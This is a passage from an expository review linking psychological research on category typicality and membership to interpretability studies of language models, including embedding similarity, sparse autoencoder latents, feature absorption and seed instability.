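Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated two of Rosch's experiments with eight categories. Four were everyday categories that earlier researchers had used (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable), and four were new ones that seem to have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). For both kinds, people gave graded ratings of how good an example each item was, and they confirmed the better examples faster when they had to decide quickly whether an item belonged.

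To check whether some people think of oddness as graded, Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, then had the same people rate the examples. The participants judged "odd number" and the other defined categories to be all-or-nothing, but still gave graded ratings.

Psychologists had treated graded ratings and faster responses as evidence that a category is structured by family resemblance. But odd numbers produce the same results without having that structure, so these results can't establish that fruit has it either. We can't tell from ratings of examples whether fruit has a sharp boundary.

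Larochelle, Richard and Soulières (2000) report in *What some effects might not be* that Armstrong and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the response times, namely that the differences in speed could not come from a graded representation based on similarity. This seems too strong, because someone could know the rule for odd numbers and also have a rough sense of what familiar odd numbers are like, which could speed up some answers. Armstrong and colleagues themselves outline a theory of this kind, similar to Osherson and Smith's split between a core and an identification procedure, before arguing that lists of attributes are too poor to describe concepts in general.

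Response times are also hard to interpret for everyday categories. Hampton (1997) reports in *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions* that how fast people classify an item depends separately on how typical it is and how often people mention it when they list the category's members. A quick "yes" to "Is a robin a bird?" may partly reflect that "bird" brings robins to mind.

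### How well typicality predicts membership

People disagree about membership itself in everyday categories. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and other items of intermediate typicality, and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

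They also had 24 other students rate how typical the items were. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used both sets of answers to test whether typicality and membership depend on the same similarity. If people judge membership by comparing an item's similarity to the prototype with a threshold, then a more typical item should never be less likely to count as a member than a less typical one. Hampton fitted a curve to 482 items in 17 categories:

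z = −2.91 + 0.57t

Here t is the item's typicality on a ten-point scale, after a correction for differences between categories. The predicted share of people who say "yes" is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below z:

| Typicality (t) | z | Predicted "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.20 | 12% |
| 5.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.08 | 86% |
| 9 | 2.22 | 99% |

The curve rises smoothly, but each person could still treat membership as all-or-nothing, as long as the threshold differs between people and shifts from one occasion to the next.

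The predictions correlated with the actual answers at 0.927, so typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in membership judgements. Some of this fit came from easy items, such as "car" for the category of animals. For the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted as members, the correlation was 0.85, so typicality still accounted for 72% of the variation.

How well typicality predicts membership depends on the category. Among the disputed items, the correlation between the two was 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish. Of the items with a typicality between 5 and 6 as fish, a fifth of the students accepted some as fish, while nine tenths accepted others. Far fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality predicted, while more people than predicted accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit.

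Hampton asked 20 more students about the items to find out why typicality and membership judgments differed. Unfamiliar things, such as lampreys, tended to get low typicality ratings even when people accepted them as members. Association with a category raised typicality, so orange juice seemed more typical of fruit than people's membership judgments would predict. Looking like a member also raised typicality more than membership, while an item's underlying nature had more influence on membership.

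The psychologist Lance Rips looked for conflicts between similarity and membership by asking people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across several such examples, 63% assigned the object to the category that varies more in size, such as pizza, but 69% found it more similar to the other category. Hampton replies that quarters may have a higher similarity threshold for membership because they vary so little. If so, we can't tell which of two categories something belongs to only from which prototype it resembles more, and a single activation cutoff for every unit in a model would also be hard to justify.

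Different thresholds cannot explain another of Rips's results. In one story, hazardous chemicals turned a birdlike creature into something like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton points out problems with how Rips asked the questions, but accepts that similarity and membership may differ in such unusual cases. However, people don't always classify things by their underlying nature. In a story Hampton used, two zebras had offspring that looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet, and only a third of people said the offspring was really a zebra.

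Hampton concedes that prototype theory does not cover prime numbers and other formally defined concepts, because we know their necessary properties by stipulation or deduction rather than observation. His reply to Armstrong and colleagues therefore does not refute their result about odd numbers. It shows that, for many everyday categories, typicality and membership correlate so closely that we must choose examples carefully to tell which one a score tracks.

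### What similarities inside models recover

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic ratings to compare people with language models. It combines two of Rosch's datasets with McCloskey and Glucksberg's, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tests more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. For each item, it uses the model's input vector for the word and the vectors at later layers when the word appears in the sentence "This is a …".

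To see whether the models group things as people do, they used k-means, a method that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector is close to the average of its cluster. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories and compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

I is the information, in bits, that an item's cluster gives about its human category. E is the amount expected by chance, and M is the amount for a perfect match. If E is 1 bit, M is 5 bits and the clusters give 3.2 bits, the AMI is (3.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.55. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance.

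Every model did better than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size made little difference in English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, scored about the same as the best layers of much larger models.

To test whether similarity matches typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between an item's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The rank correlation between these cosines and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models. With input vectors, the correlation was about 0.25 to 0.40 for Word2Vec, GloVe and most encoders (models such as BERT that process a whole text at once), but below 0.15 for most next-word predictors, the kind behind chatbots. The layers that separated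 the categories best did even worse on typicality than the input vectors. Results for typicality were similarly weak in four other languages.

Disagreement among people can't account for correlations this low, because the average ratings of different groups of people agree much more closely.

The results for categories call for more caution, because the "human categories" are the lists in which psychologists placed the items. Shani and colleagues mention the bat as an atypical bird in Rosch's 1973 data, so a model could score lower for correctly separating bats from birds. Each item also has only one category, however much people disagree about it. The AMI scores are evidence that models distinguish birds from furniture, but they are little help in determining whether a model would count bookends as furniture.

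Shani and colleagues suggest that models favour compact representations and lose finer distinctions that people keep. They measure compactness by adding two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of the items from the centre of their cluster)

The first term is the number of bits of information that a cluster gives about which item is in it, and β was 1. A lower L is better, and the clusters derived from the models always had a lower L than the human categories. But k-means forms clusters by reducing the distances in the second term, which gives them an advantage over categories that people formed without using the model's vectors. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that compression explains the poor results for typicality.

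### The same test with signatures

Cosines use every entry of a vector, including many that may have nothing to do with birds. Latents should make it easier to compare only meaningful properties. Bolik and colleagues therefore repeated Shani and colleagues' experiment with signatures, measuring the similarity of two words as the number of latents active for both divided by the number active for at least one. If "robin" activates 50 latents and "bird" activates 40, with 18 in common, the similarity is 18/72 = 0.25.

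Signatures matched human categories and typicality ratings no better than the original vectors did. Clusters based on signatures still resembled the human categories to some extent, but in many settings their best AMI was lower than that of the vectors. In most categories, the correlations with human typicality ratings were close to zero. Ranking items by shared latents gave an order closer to the cosine ranking than to the human one, so the SAEs apparently reproduced part of the model's similarity structure without bringing it closer to human judgments. These results come mainly from the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, though Bolik and colleagues also tested other models.

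This way of counting latents may have hidden some of the information. When a word consists of several tokens, its signature includes every latent that is active on any of them. Suppose "bird" has 40 active latents, and two kinds of bird each share 20 of them. If the first bird's name is one token with 50 active latents, its similarity to "bird" is 20/70 = 0.29. If the second bird's name is three tokens with 110 active latents in total, its similarity is 20/130 = 0.15. The second bird would seem less typical only because its name is split into more tokens.

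Unstable signatures could also have added noise, since the same researchers found that a single adjective can turn off a large share of a noun's latents. But neither problem explains why Shani and colleagues, who didn't use latents, also found weak correlations.

### Sorting by the nearest prototype

Model vectors can support very accurate sorting when researchers derive them from definitions instead of single words. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a few definitions paired with the words they define, followed by a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the model's vector at the point where it was about to produce the defined word. Using a definition avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat", which can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment.

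They then assigned each item to the category with the nearest average, as in the geometric version of prototype theory, leaving that item out of the averages. With 24 example definitions, this was correct for 90.6% of 962 objects in 23 categories. The same method was correct for 77.9% with FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, and 85.1% with vectors for separate word senses.

This 91% is not directly comparable with an AMI of 0.55. Xu and colleagues gave the classifier the category labels of every other item, whereas k-means grouped items without labels. They also excluded objects that belonged to more than one category. This left each object with a single correct category, but it removed some of the cases where typicality and membership are most likely to conflict.

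A prototype rule can succeed even if the model doesn't store prototypes. Xu and colleagues got similar accuracy with an exemplar rule, which compares a new item with individual members of a category instead of their average. Either rule works if the members of a category lie close together and far from everything else.

The same vectors contain graded information. To rank animals by size, Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and measured how far each animal lay along the resulting direction. They did this for 52 combinations of a category and an attribute, after giving the model the two extreme examples for each. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. A model that can place animals on scales such as size and danger probably also has information relevant to how typical they are.

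### Do models behave as if they know what is typical?

Models' behaviour also suggests that they have some of this information, though how much depends on the test. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as fir trees, dogs and drinking glasses. They then tested eight models on the answers by measuring which of several sentences each model gave the highest probability, relative to the sentence's length.

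When given up to ten kinds of something, the models identified it from 187 options 84% to 98% of the time. They chose correctly among 12 broader categories, such as plants and vehicles, only 38% to 64% of the time. The difference may be partly because the name of a kind often includes the name of the thing. The Italian for a Christmas tree is *abete di Natale*, literally a Christmas fir, so a model can recognise it as a kind of fir from the wording alone.

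To test typicality, Pedrotti and colleagues compared the kind that came to people's minds most readily with the kind that came least readily. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the kind that came to mind more readily in 73% of cases where people had named few kinds and 61% where they had named many. Some of the other models did no better than guessing. As with the vectors, the models were better at identifying the category than at identifying its best example.

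However, these tests do not measure typicality very directly. The first example people think of is not always the one they would rate most typical, and a model may assign a higher probability to a sentence because it contains a more common phrase. In a 2024 study cited by Pedrotti and colleagues, Heyman and Heyman had ChatGPT rate how typical things were. Its ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. ChatGPT was not among the models that Shani and colleagues could examine internally, but the result shows that a language model can give sensible typicality ratings. A weak correlation between a model's vectors and human typicality ratings is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks information about which birds are typical.

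### Good categories with the wrong order inside them

If model similarities worked like a simple prototype, they should reproduce typicality well and make mistakes about membership. The studies of vectors and signatures found almost the reverse: they recovered broad categories fairly well and the order within them badly. This is possible because separating categories and ordering their members are different tasks. Here is an example with invented similarities:

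| Item | Typicality rank as a bird | Similarity to "bird" | Rank by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Dove | 2 | 0.58 | 4 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Penguin | 4 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Chair | – | 0.22 | – |
| Table | – | 0.25 | – |

A cutoff of 0.4 separates the birds from the furniture perfectly. For n items without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For the four birds, Σd² is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The similarities sort these items without error and contain no information about which birds people find typical.

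One likely reason for the weak typicality results is that the studies compared items with the vector for the category word, such as "bird". The closest counterpart of a prototype would be the average vector for birds, which need not be close to the vector for the word. A word's vector also reflects how people use the word in sentences, and people use "furniture" rather differently from "chair". Xu and colleagues sorted items by comparing them with averages, but did not report whether the items nearest the average were the most typical.

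Hampton argues that typicality is similarity on the attributes that belong to the concept, weighted by their importance. Cosine similarity is not restricted to those attributes, so two words may have a high cosine because both are common or both appear in recipes. A probe trained to recognise birds could give more weight to the relevant differences, so the poor results for cosines do not necessarily extend to probes.

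Models that learn only from text may also lack some of the information people use. When Xu and colleagues had the model choose the odd one out of three objects, it had the most trouble where human choices depended on colour or texture. In Hampton's data, appearance influences typicality particularly strongly, so a model with less visual information could plausibly be better at judging membership than typicality.

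### How to test a single unit

These studies compared whole vectors, sets of latents or the probabilities of sentences. The prediction concerns how strongly a single unit labelled "bird" responds to a robin and to a penguin, which none of them measured. Bolik and colleagues counted each latent only as on or off, so a latent with an activity of 9 for "robin" and 3 for "penguin" would have contributed equally to both signatures. A latent's activity could therefore follow typicality closely even though the overlap of signatures did not.

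To test this, researchers would need to include non-members that resemble members. Suppose the "bird" latent has an activation of 9 for robins, 3 for penguins, 5 for bats and 0 for furniture. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1 on the two birds and nine pieces of furniture. Adding the bat to the non-members would lower the AUROC only to 0.95, because just one of the 20 pairs of a member and a non-member, the penguin and the bat, would be in the wrong order. With the bat as the only non-member, the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. An average over mostly easy cases can therefore hide the failure that the prediction is about, much as including "car" made it easier for Hampton to predict which things people call animals.

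The test would also have to separate typicality from familiarity. Penguins and robins differ in how often people write about them and in what they write. A weak response to an obscure but typical songbird would suggest that the unit's activation varies with familiarity. Researchers could compare birds that are equally common in text but differ in typicality, using the same sentences for each.

Odd numbers would make an especially clean test, because whether a number is odd depends only on its last digit and is not disputed. Researchers could pair each odd number with an even neighbour of the same length, such as 447 with 448. If the unit responded more strongly to 3 than to 447, something other than oddness would be affecting it, but it could still separate odd numbers from even ones perfectly. If it also responded more strongly to 4 than to the less familiar 447, no cutoff could include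 447 without including 4.

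## Does a unit respond to everything its label covers?

A latent labelled "bird" may be inactive on many passages about birds, and the label would not show it. The model that writes the label is given only passages on which the latent is active, usually the ones with the strongest activations. It can identify what those passages have in common, but not which other passages about birds leave the latent inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *A is for Absorption* that the strongest examples may be misleading for this reason.

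### Precision and sensitivity

A label can be wrong about a unit in two ways, and each has its own measure. Precision is how often the label fits when the unit is active, and sensitivity is how often the unit is active when the label fits:

precision = (cases where the unit is active and the label fits) / (cases where the unit is active)

sensitivity = (cases where the unit is active and the label fits) / (cases where the label fits)

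Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages are about birds and the "bird" latent is active on 80 passages:

| | About birds | Not about birds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent on | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Latent off | 40 | 880 | 920 |

The precision is 60/80 = 75% and the sensitivity is 60/100 = 60%. If the 20 strongest activations all come from passages about birds, the label will look perfect. Someone who read all 80 active passages would find the 20 false alarms but not the 40 passages about birds where the unit was inactive.

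Chanin and colleagues measured both kinds of error for an indisputable concept, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B, for which Google has released a large collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. When an SAE had few latents active at once, its best latent for a letter tended to have high precision and low sensitivity. When many were active, the best latent tended to have low precision and high sensitivity. No SAE's latents did as well as linear probes on the raw activations, so the activations contained information about first letters that the best single latents missed.

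### Testing latents on new passages

Few concepts are as easy to check as first letters. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity more generally by testing latents on newly written passages. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked for ten more of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated it. They left the label out of the request because labels were sometimes too general for the new passages to capture what the latent responded to.

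They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but a high label score did not guarantee sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

A latent would also score badly if the new passages were poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent, next to passages that had activated it. People rated 79% of these passages "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one unrelated. For real activating passages, the "indistinguishable" rate was 83%.

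Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller SAEs, in all seven designs they tested.

These averages probably overstate how well latents cover their labels. The new passages imitated examples that, for the most part, strongly activated the latent, so they rarely included the unusual cases that a label also covers. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare latents and those that often turned off when the passages were shortened, which removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

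### How a specific latent takes over

One reason a latent can be off for an ordinary case is absorption, in which a more specific latent is active instead of the general one. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma Scope that is active on most words beginning with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It is off for "short", although the model can spell the word, and another latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants is active instead.

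To see how this happens, let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. In this simplified picture, the activation for "sun" is s and the activation for "short" is s + t. An SAE can represent the two words in either of these ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that turn on the S latent | s | s − t |
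| Direction the S latent adds | s | s |
| Weights that turn on the "short" latent | t | t |
| Direction the "short" latent adds | t | s + t |
| Activity on "sun" | S latent 1 | S latent 1 |
| Activity on "short" | S latent 1, "short" latent 1 | "short" latent 1 |

With absorption, the S latent's score on "short" is (s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent is off. The "short" latent reconstructs s + t on its own. Both words are reconstructed perfectly with or without absorption, but SAE training also penalises activity, and absorption cuts the total activity on "short" from 2 to 1. If "short" makes up a share p of all tokens and other words with S make up a share q, the average activity falls from q + 2p to q + p. With p = 1% and q = 9%, it falls from 0.11 to 0.10.

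Chanin and colleagues prove that in this setting the penalty keeps falling as absorption increases, as long as the specific concept never occurs without the general one. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising activity. In those SAEs, absorption leaves room for another latent to be active.

The language model itself still has the information that "short" begins with S, but that information has evidently moved into the "short" latent. When Chanin and colleagues set this latent to zero, the model's preference for S over other letters dropped far more than when they zeroed any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

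Absorption can also be partial. In a simulation where the strength of the general direction varied, the general latent activated at only 0.22, instead of 1, when the specific concept was also present. Such a weak response could easily look like a sign that the case is atypical.

Splitting is related to absorption but less troublesome. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a capital "L" and another for words beginning with a lowercase "l". Each has low sensitivity for "starts with L", but narrower labels would describe them accurately, and together they cover the concept. After absorption, by contrast, the general latent has exceptions that no sensible label would mention.

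### Nested dictionaries

If absorption comes from the training objective, a different objective should reduce it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose dictionaries are nested like Russian dolls. Their largest had 65,536 latents, and it had to reconstruct each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

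‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 latents and the "short" latent comes later. The first reconstruction of "short" cannot use the "short" latent, so turning off the S latent would make that reconstruction worse.

In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for comparable ordinary ones. Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one latent to represent each letter, while the ordinary ones used three. Matryoshka SAEs had modest drawbacks: they captured 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

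Bussmann and colleagues saw the same improvement in a tiny model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general one no longer activated on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent still activated on the name.

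The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better in other respects is weaker. They did particularly well on two tests of how cleanly latents isolate a concept, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found both tests unreliable. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE was trained. The audit did not cover the absorption rate. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs whose sensitivity fell with size in the study by Tian and colleagues, so nesting evidently doesn't remove every cause of misses.

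### One unit, several descriptions

A label can also be too narrow, leaving out other things the unit responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling method that looks for these. PRISM takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster separately.

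Earlier researchers had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM produced several unrelated labels for it, including "Personal experiences or opinions", quantities and time periods, and words such as "a" before a noun. Any one of these labels alone would leave many of the neuron's strong activations unexplained.

PRISM always makes five clusters, so five labels are not evidence that a unit responds to five concepts. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar a unit's labels are. They also test each label by generating texts that fit it and checking whether the unit is more active on these than on ordinary texts. In GPT-2 XL, the average AUROC was 0.85 for each neuron's best label but only 0.65 across all five. With labels taken at random from other neurons, the figures were 0.65 and 0.52. The best of five labels can thus score fairly well by chance,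 and many of PRISM's labels fit only loosely. The results are better evidence that one label is often incomplete than that a typical neuron responds to five separate concepts.

A unit that needs several descriptions may still represent a single concept. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Cammarata about a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. He suggests that it detects a shape the two share. If so, the neuron represents one concept that people have no word for.

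### Different dictionaries, different units

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may find different latents, so there may not be one right latent to look for, although we have assumed so far that there is.

Dictionary size is one reason a unit may not respond to everything its label covers. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Since training rewards low activity, the larger SAE may well learn a latent for "blue square" and none for "blue". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A latent for Einstein,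 for example, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had in another form. Bussmann and colleagues report that only about a third of the latents were new when the dictionary doubled in size.

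Even two SAEs of the same size can differ, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets these weights. They counted a latent as shared if its weights and its direction each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Smaller SAEs trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

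Some of the unshared latents had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason for the differences between SAEs, because longer training tends to increase absorption but made the SAEs more alike.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more encouraging consistency of about 0.80 between runs on a language model's activations. However, they measured the average cosine between matched latents, which is not comparable with the share of latents that pass a cutoff. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half would pass a cutoff of 0.7.

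Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable latents were active less often and responded mainly to features such as punctuation, capital letters and word fragments. Removing them barely changed the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

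As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. We can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east of a starting point or by its distance along two diagonals, but the second system has no axis for "north". Similarly, two SAEs can contain the same information about a concept even if only one of them has a latent for it.

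This makes the dependence on seeds less worrying for common, important patterns. But an average over all texts is weak evidence about rare patterns, because a latent that is active on one text in 100,000 could matter a great deal for that text and hardly affect the average.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues offer an exact way to state these mismatches. They treat a human concept as the set C of all inputs it applies to, and a unit as the set U of all inputs on which it is active. The mismatch is the set of inputs that belong to one but not the other:

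mismatch = (C \ U) ∪ (U \ C)

The first part contains the misses and the second contains the false alarms. For the "bird" latent above, the mismatch is 40 + 20 = 60 of the 1,000 passages, or 6%. Even a latent that was never active would have a mismatch of only 10%, because so few passages are about birds, so it is important to report the two parts separately.

Splitting divides U into several smaller sets that barely overlap and together cover about the same inputs. Absorption removes from U the inputs that a narrower concept covers, as when the set for "starts with S" loses "short". In either case, recovering the concept requires counting an input as a member if any of several latents is active.

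Zhang and colleagues applied this to first letters in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the latents active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. The tokens that activated this latent approximately matched those beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. Most of the chosen latents were too broad. The one for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such latents tended to be active on tokens with the letter in second place. The best short description was something like "the letter near the start". Requiring 70% sensitivity excluded the narrowest latents, so the method was more likely to find false alarms than misses.

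The experiment also complicates the simple account of absorption. In one SAE, the latent for S missed 682 tokens, and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st". But that latent was also active on "estanding", which doesn't begin with S. Almost none of the latents that took over from a letter's latent responded only to tokens beginning with that letter, and about half of the tokens they responded to began with other letters. These latents look more like groupings that overlap with a letter than subcategories of it.

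Like signatures, these sets record only whether a latent is active, so comparing them can't show whether the latent responds more strongly to robins than to penguins.

### Untypical members or a by-product of training?

The 40 passages that the "bird" latent missed could be about atypical birds, such as penguins and ostriches, or typical ones, such as robins. A prototype with a high threshold would miss the penguins. Absorption could instead leave the latent active for penguins but not for robins, because it requires a separate "robin" latent and saves more activity when the word is more common.

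A by-product of training explains much of the evidence on misses better than a prototype does. "Short" is not an atypical word beginning with S, and "Lily" is not an atypical female name. Most of the missed passages that Tian and colleagues showed to people were indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, so the latents missed cases that seemed typical. Differences between seeds cannot reflect the language model's concepts, since the model was the same each time.

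The false alarms look more like errors a prototype would produce. A latent that activates on tokens with "b" in second place, near the start rather than at it, is a little like a prototype of birds that also matches bats. But none of these studies compared a latent's errors with human typicality ratings, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

To find out why a latent misses some passages about birds, researchers could train a linear probe for birds on the raw activations and test it on those passages. If the probe detected birds in them and a "robin" latent was active on them, absorption would be the likely explanation, and a Matryoshka SAE might restore the missing cases. If the probe and several differently trained SAEs all missed the penguins, despite plenty of penguin examples in the probe's training data, the problem would probably lie in how the model represents birds.

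## Does a unit mean the same thing in every context?

Many people will call the same container a cup if they imagine coffee in it and a bowl if they imagine mashed potatoes. The prediction about context was that the meaning of a unit in a language model also changes with its setting, so a cutoff that works in one conversation would fail in another, or steering would have a different effect there.

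### Cups, beverages and the Mafia

The linguist William Labov published the experiment with cups and bowls in 1973. He showed people line drawings of containers, some about as wide as they were deep and others wider. People named each drawing without any context and also while imagining a scene, such as someone drinking coffee from the container or the container sitting on a dinner table, filled with mashed potatoes. They were more likely to call the wider containers bowls, and they switched from "cup" to "bowl" at a smaller width when they imagined food.

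Labov summarised the results in a formula. A round container counts as a cup if its width and depth are in a ratio of 1 ± r, where r can be at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

Each α is a positive amount if the container has a particular attribute, such as a handle or being used for hot drinks, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose these two attributes are worth 0.3 each and we ignore the rest. A container with a handle and a ratio of 1.5 is a cup when it holds coffee, because the limit is then 1.6. When it holds cold food, the limit is 1.3, so it is not a cup. The same formula gives both answers because what the container is used for is one of its inputs.

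In 1983, the psychologists Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben found that a sentence can change which members of a category are typical. People read, for example, that two secretaries gossiped over a beverage during their midmorning break, then rated on a nine-point scale how well various drinks fitted the beverage in the sentence. Scott (2003) reports in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* that coffee and tea seemed much more typical than they did without a sentence. The order was coffee, tea, milk for the secretaries, but coffee, milk, tea for a truck driver having a beverage and a donut at a truck stop. Similarity to the best example can't explain the second order, because tea is more like coffee than milk is. Roth and Shoben concluded that context completely restructures typicality, according to Dieciuc and Folstein (2018) in *Typicality*.

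Some categories exist only because of a context. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". Twelve students read short stories that introduced eight such categories. For each category, they marked which of six items belonged and ranked all six from best to worst. Their rankings agreed closely, with an average of 0.87 between pairs of students, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students were less sure where a category ended. For example, they disagreed about whether moving to Reno counted as a way to escape for a man hiding from the Mafia in Las Vegas.

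Barsalou then compared nine of these made-up categories, such as ways to escape the Mafia, with nine common ones, such as birds and furniture. When 20 students each named the first four members that came to mind, the group gave an average of 37 different answers per made-up category and 20 per common one. The students evidently had no familiar list to draw on for the made-up categories. But when 12 other students rated how typical some of these answers were, they agreed with each other about as much for the made-up categories (0.56) as for the common ones (0.50). People can therefore produce a clear order of typicality for a category they have only just thought of, so such an order is no evidence that they have a prototype stored in memory.

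### A stable core or a new concept each time?

In 1987, Barsalou called stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction". According to Scott's summary of his evidence, two people's typicality ratings usually correlated at only 0.30 to 0.60, while one person's ratings on two occasions, up to a month apart, correlated at about 0.80. American students also rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American point of view, but gave high ratings to swans and peacocks from what they thought was a Chinese point of view.

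These numbers are compatible with the near-perfect agreement that Rosch reported, because she compared the averages of large groups. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k people should correlate at about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 100, this comes to 30/30.7, or 0.98. Group averages can therefore be very stable even though individuals differ a great deal.

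Scott defends stable concepts. He argues that people who rate drinks for the secretaries are using a different concept, something like "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", so their concept of a beverage need not have changed. In his own experiment, one group of students rated lists of items on paper, a category at a time, while another rated 200 items from ten categories one by one, in random order. For the four categories that both groups rated, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. The surrounding list apparently matters little, but the students weren't given a situation to imagine, and the correlations are again between group averages.

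One view is that a person has a stable concept, and context adds to it or selects from it. In Barsalou's own 1983 model, for example, "basketball" always brings to mind "round", but it brings to mind "floats" only when there is water around. The competing view is that people build a concept from whatever they know each time they need it, and no part of it has to stay the same.

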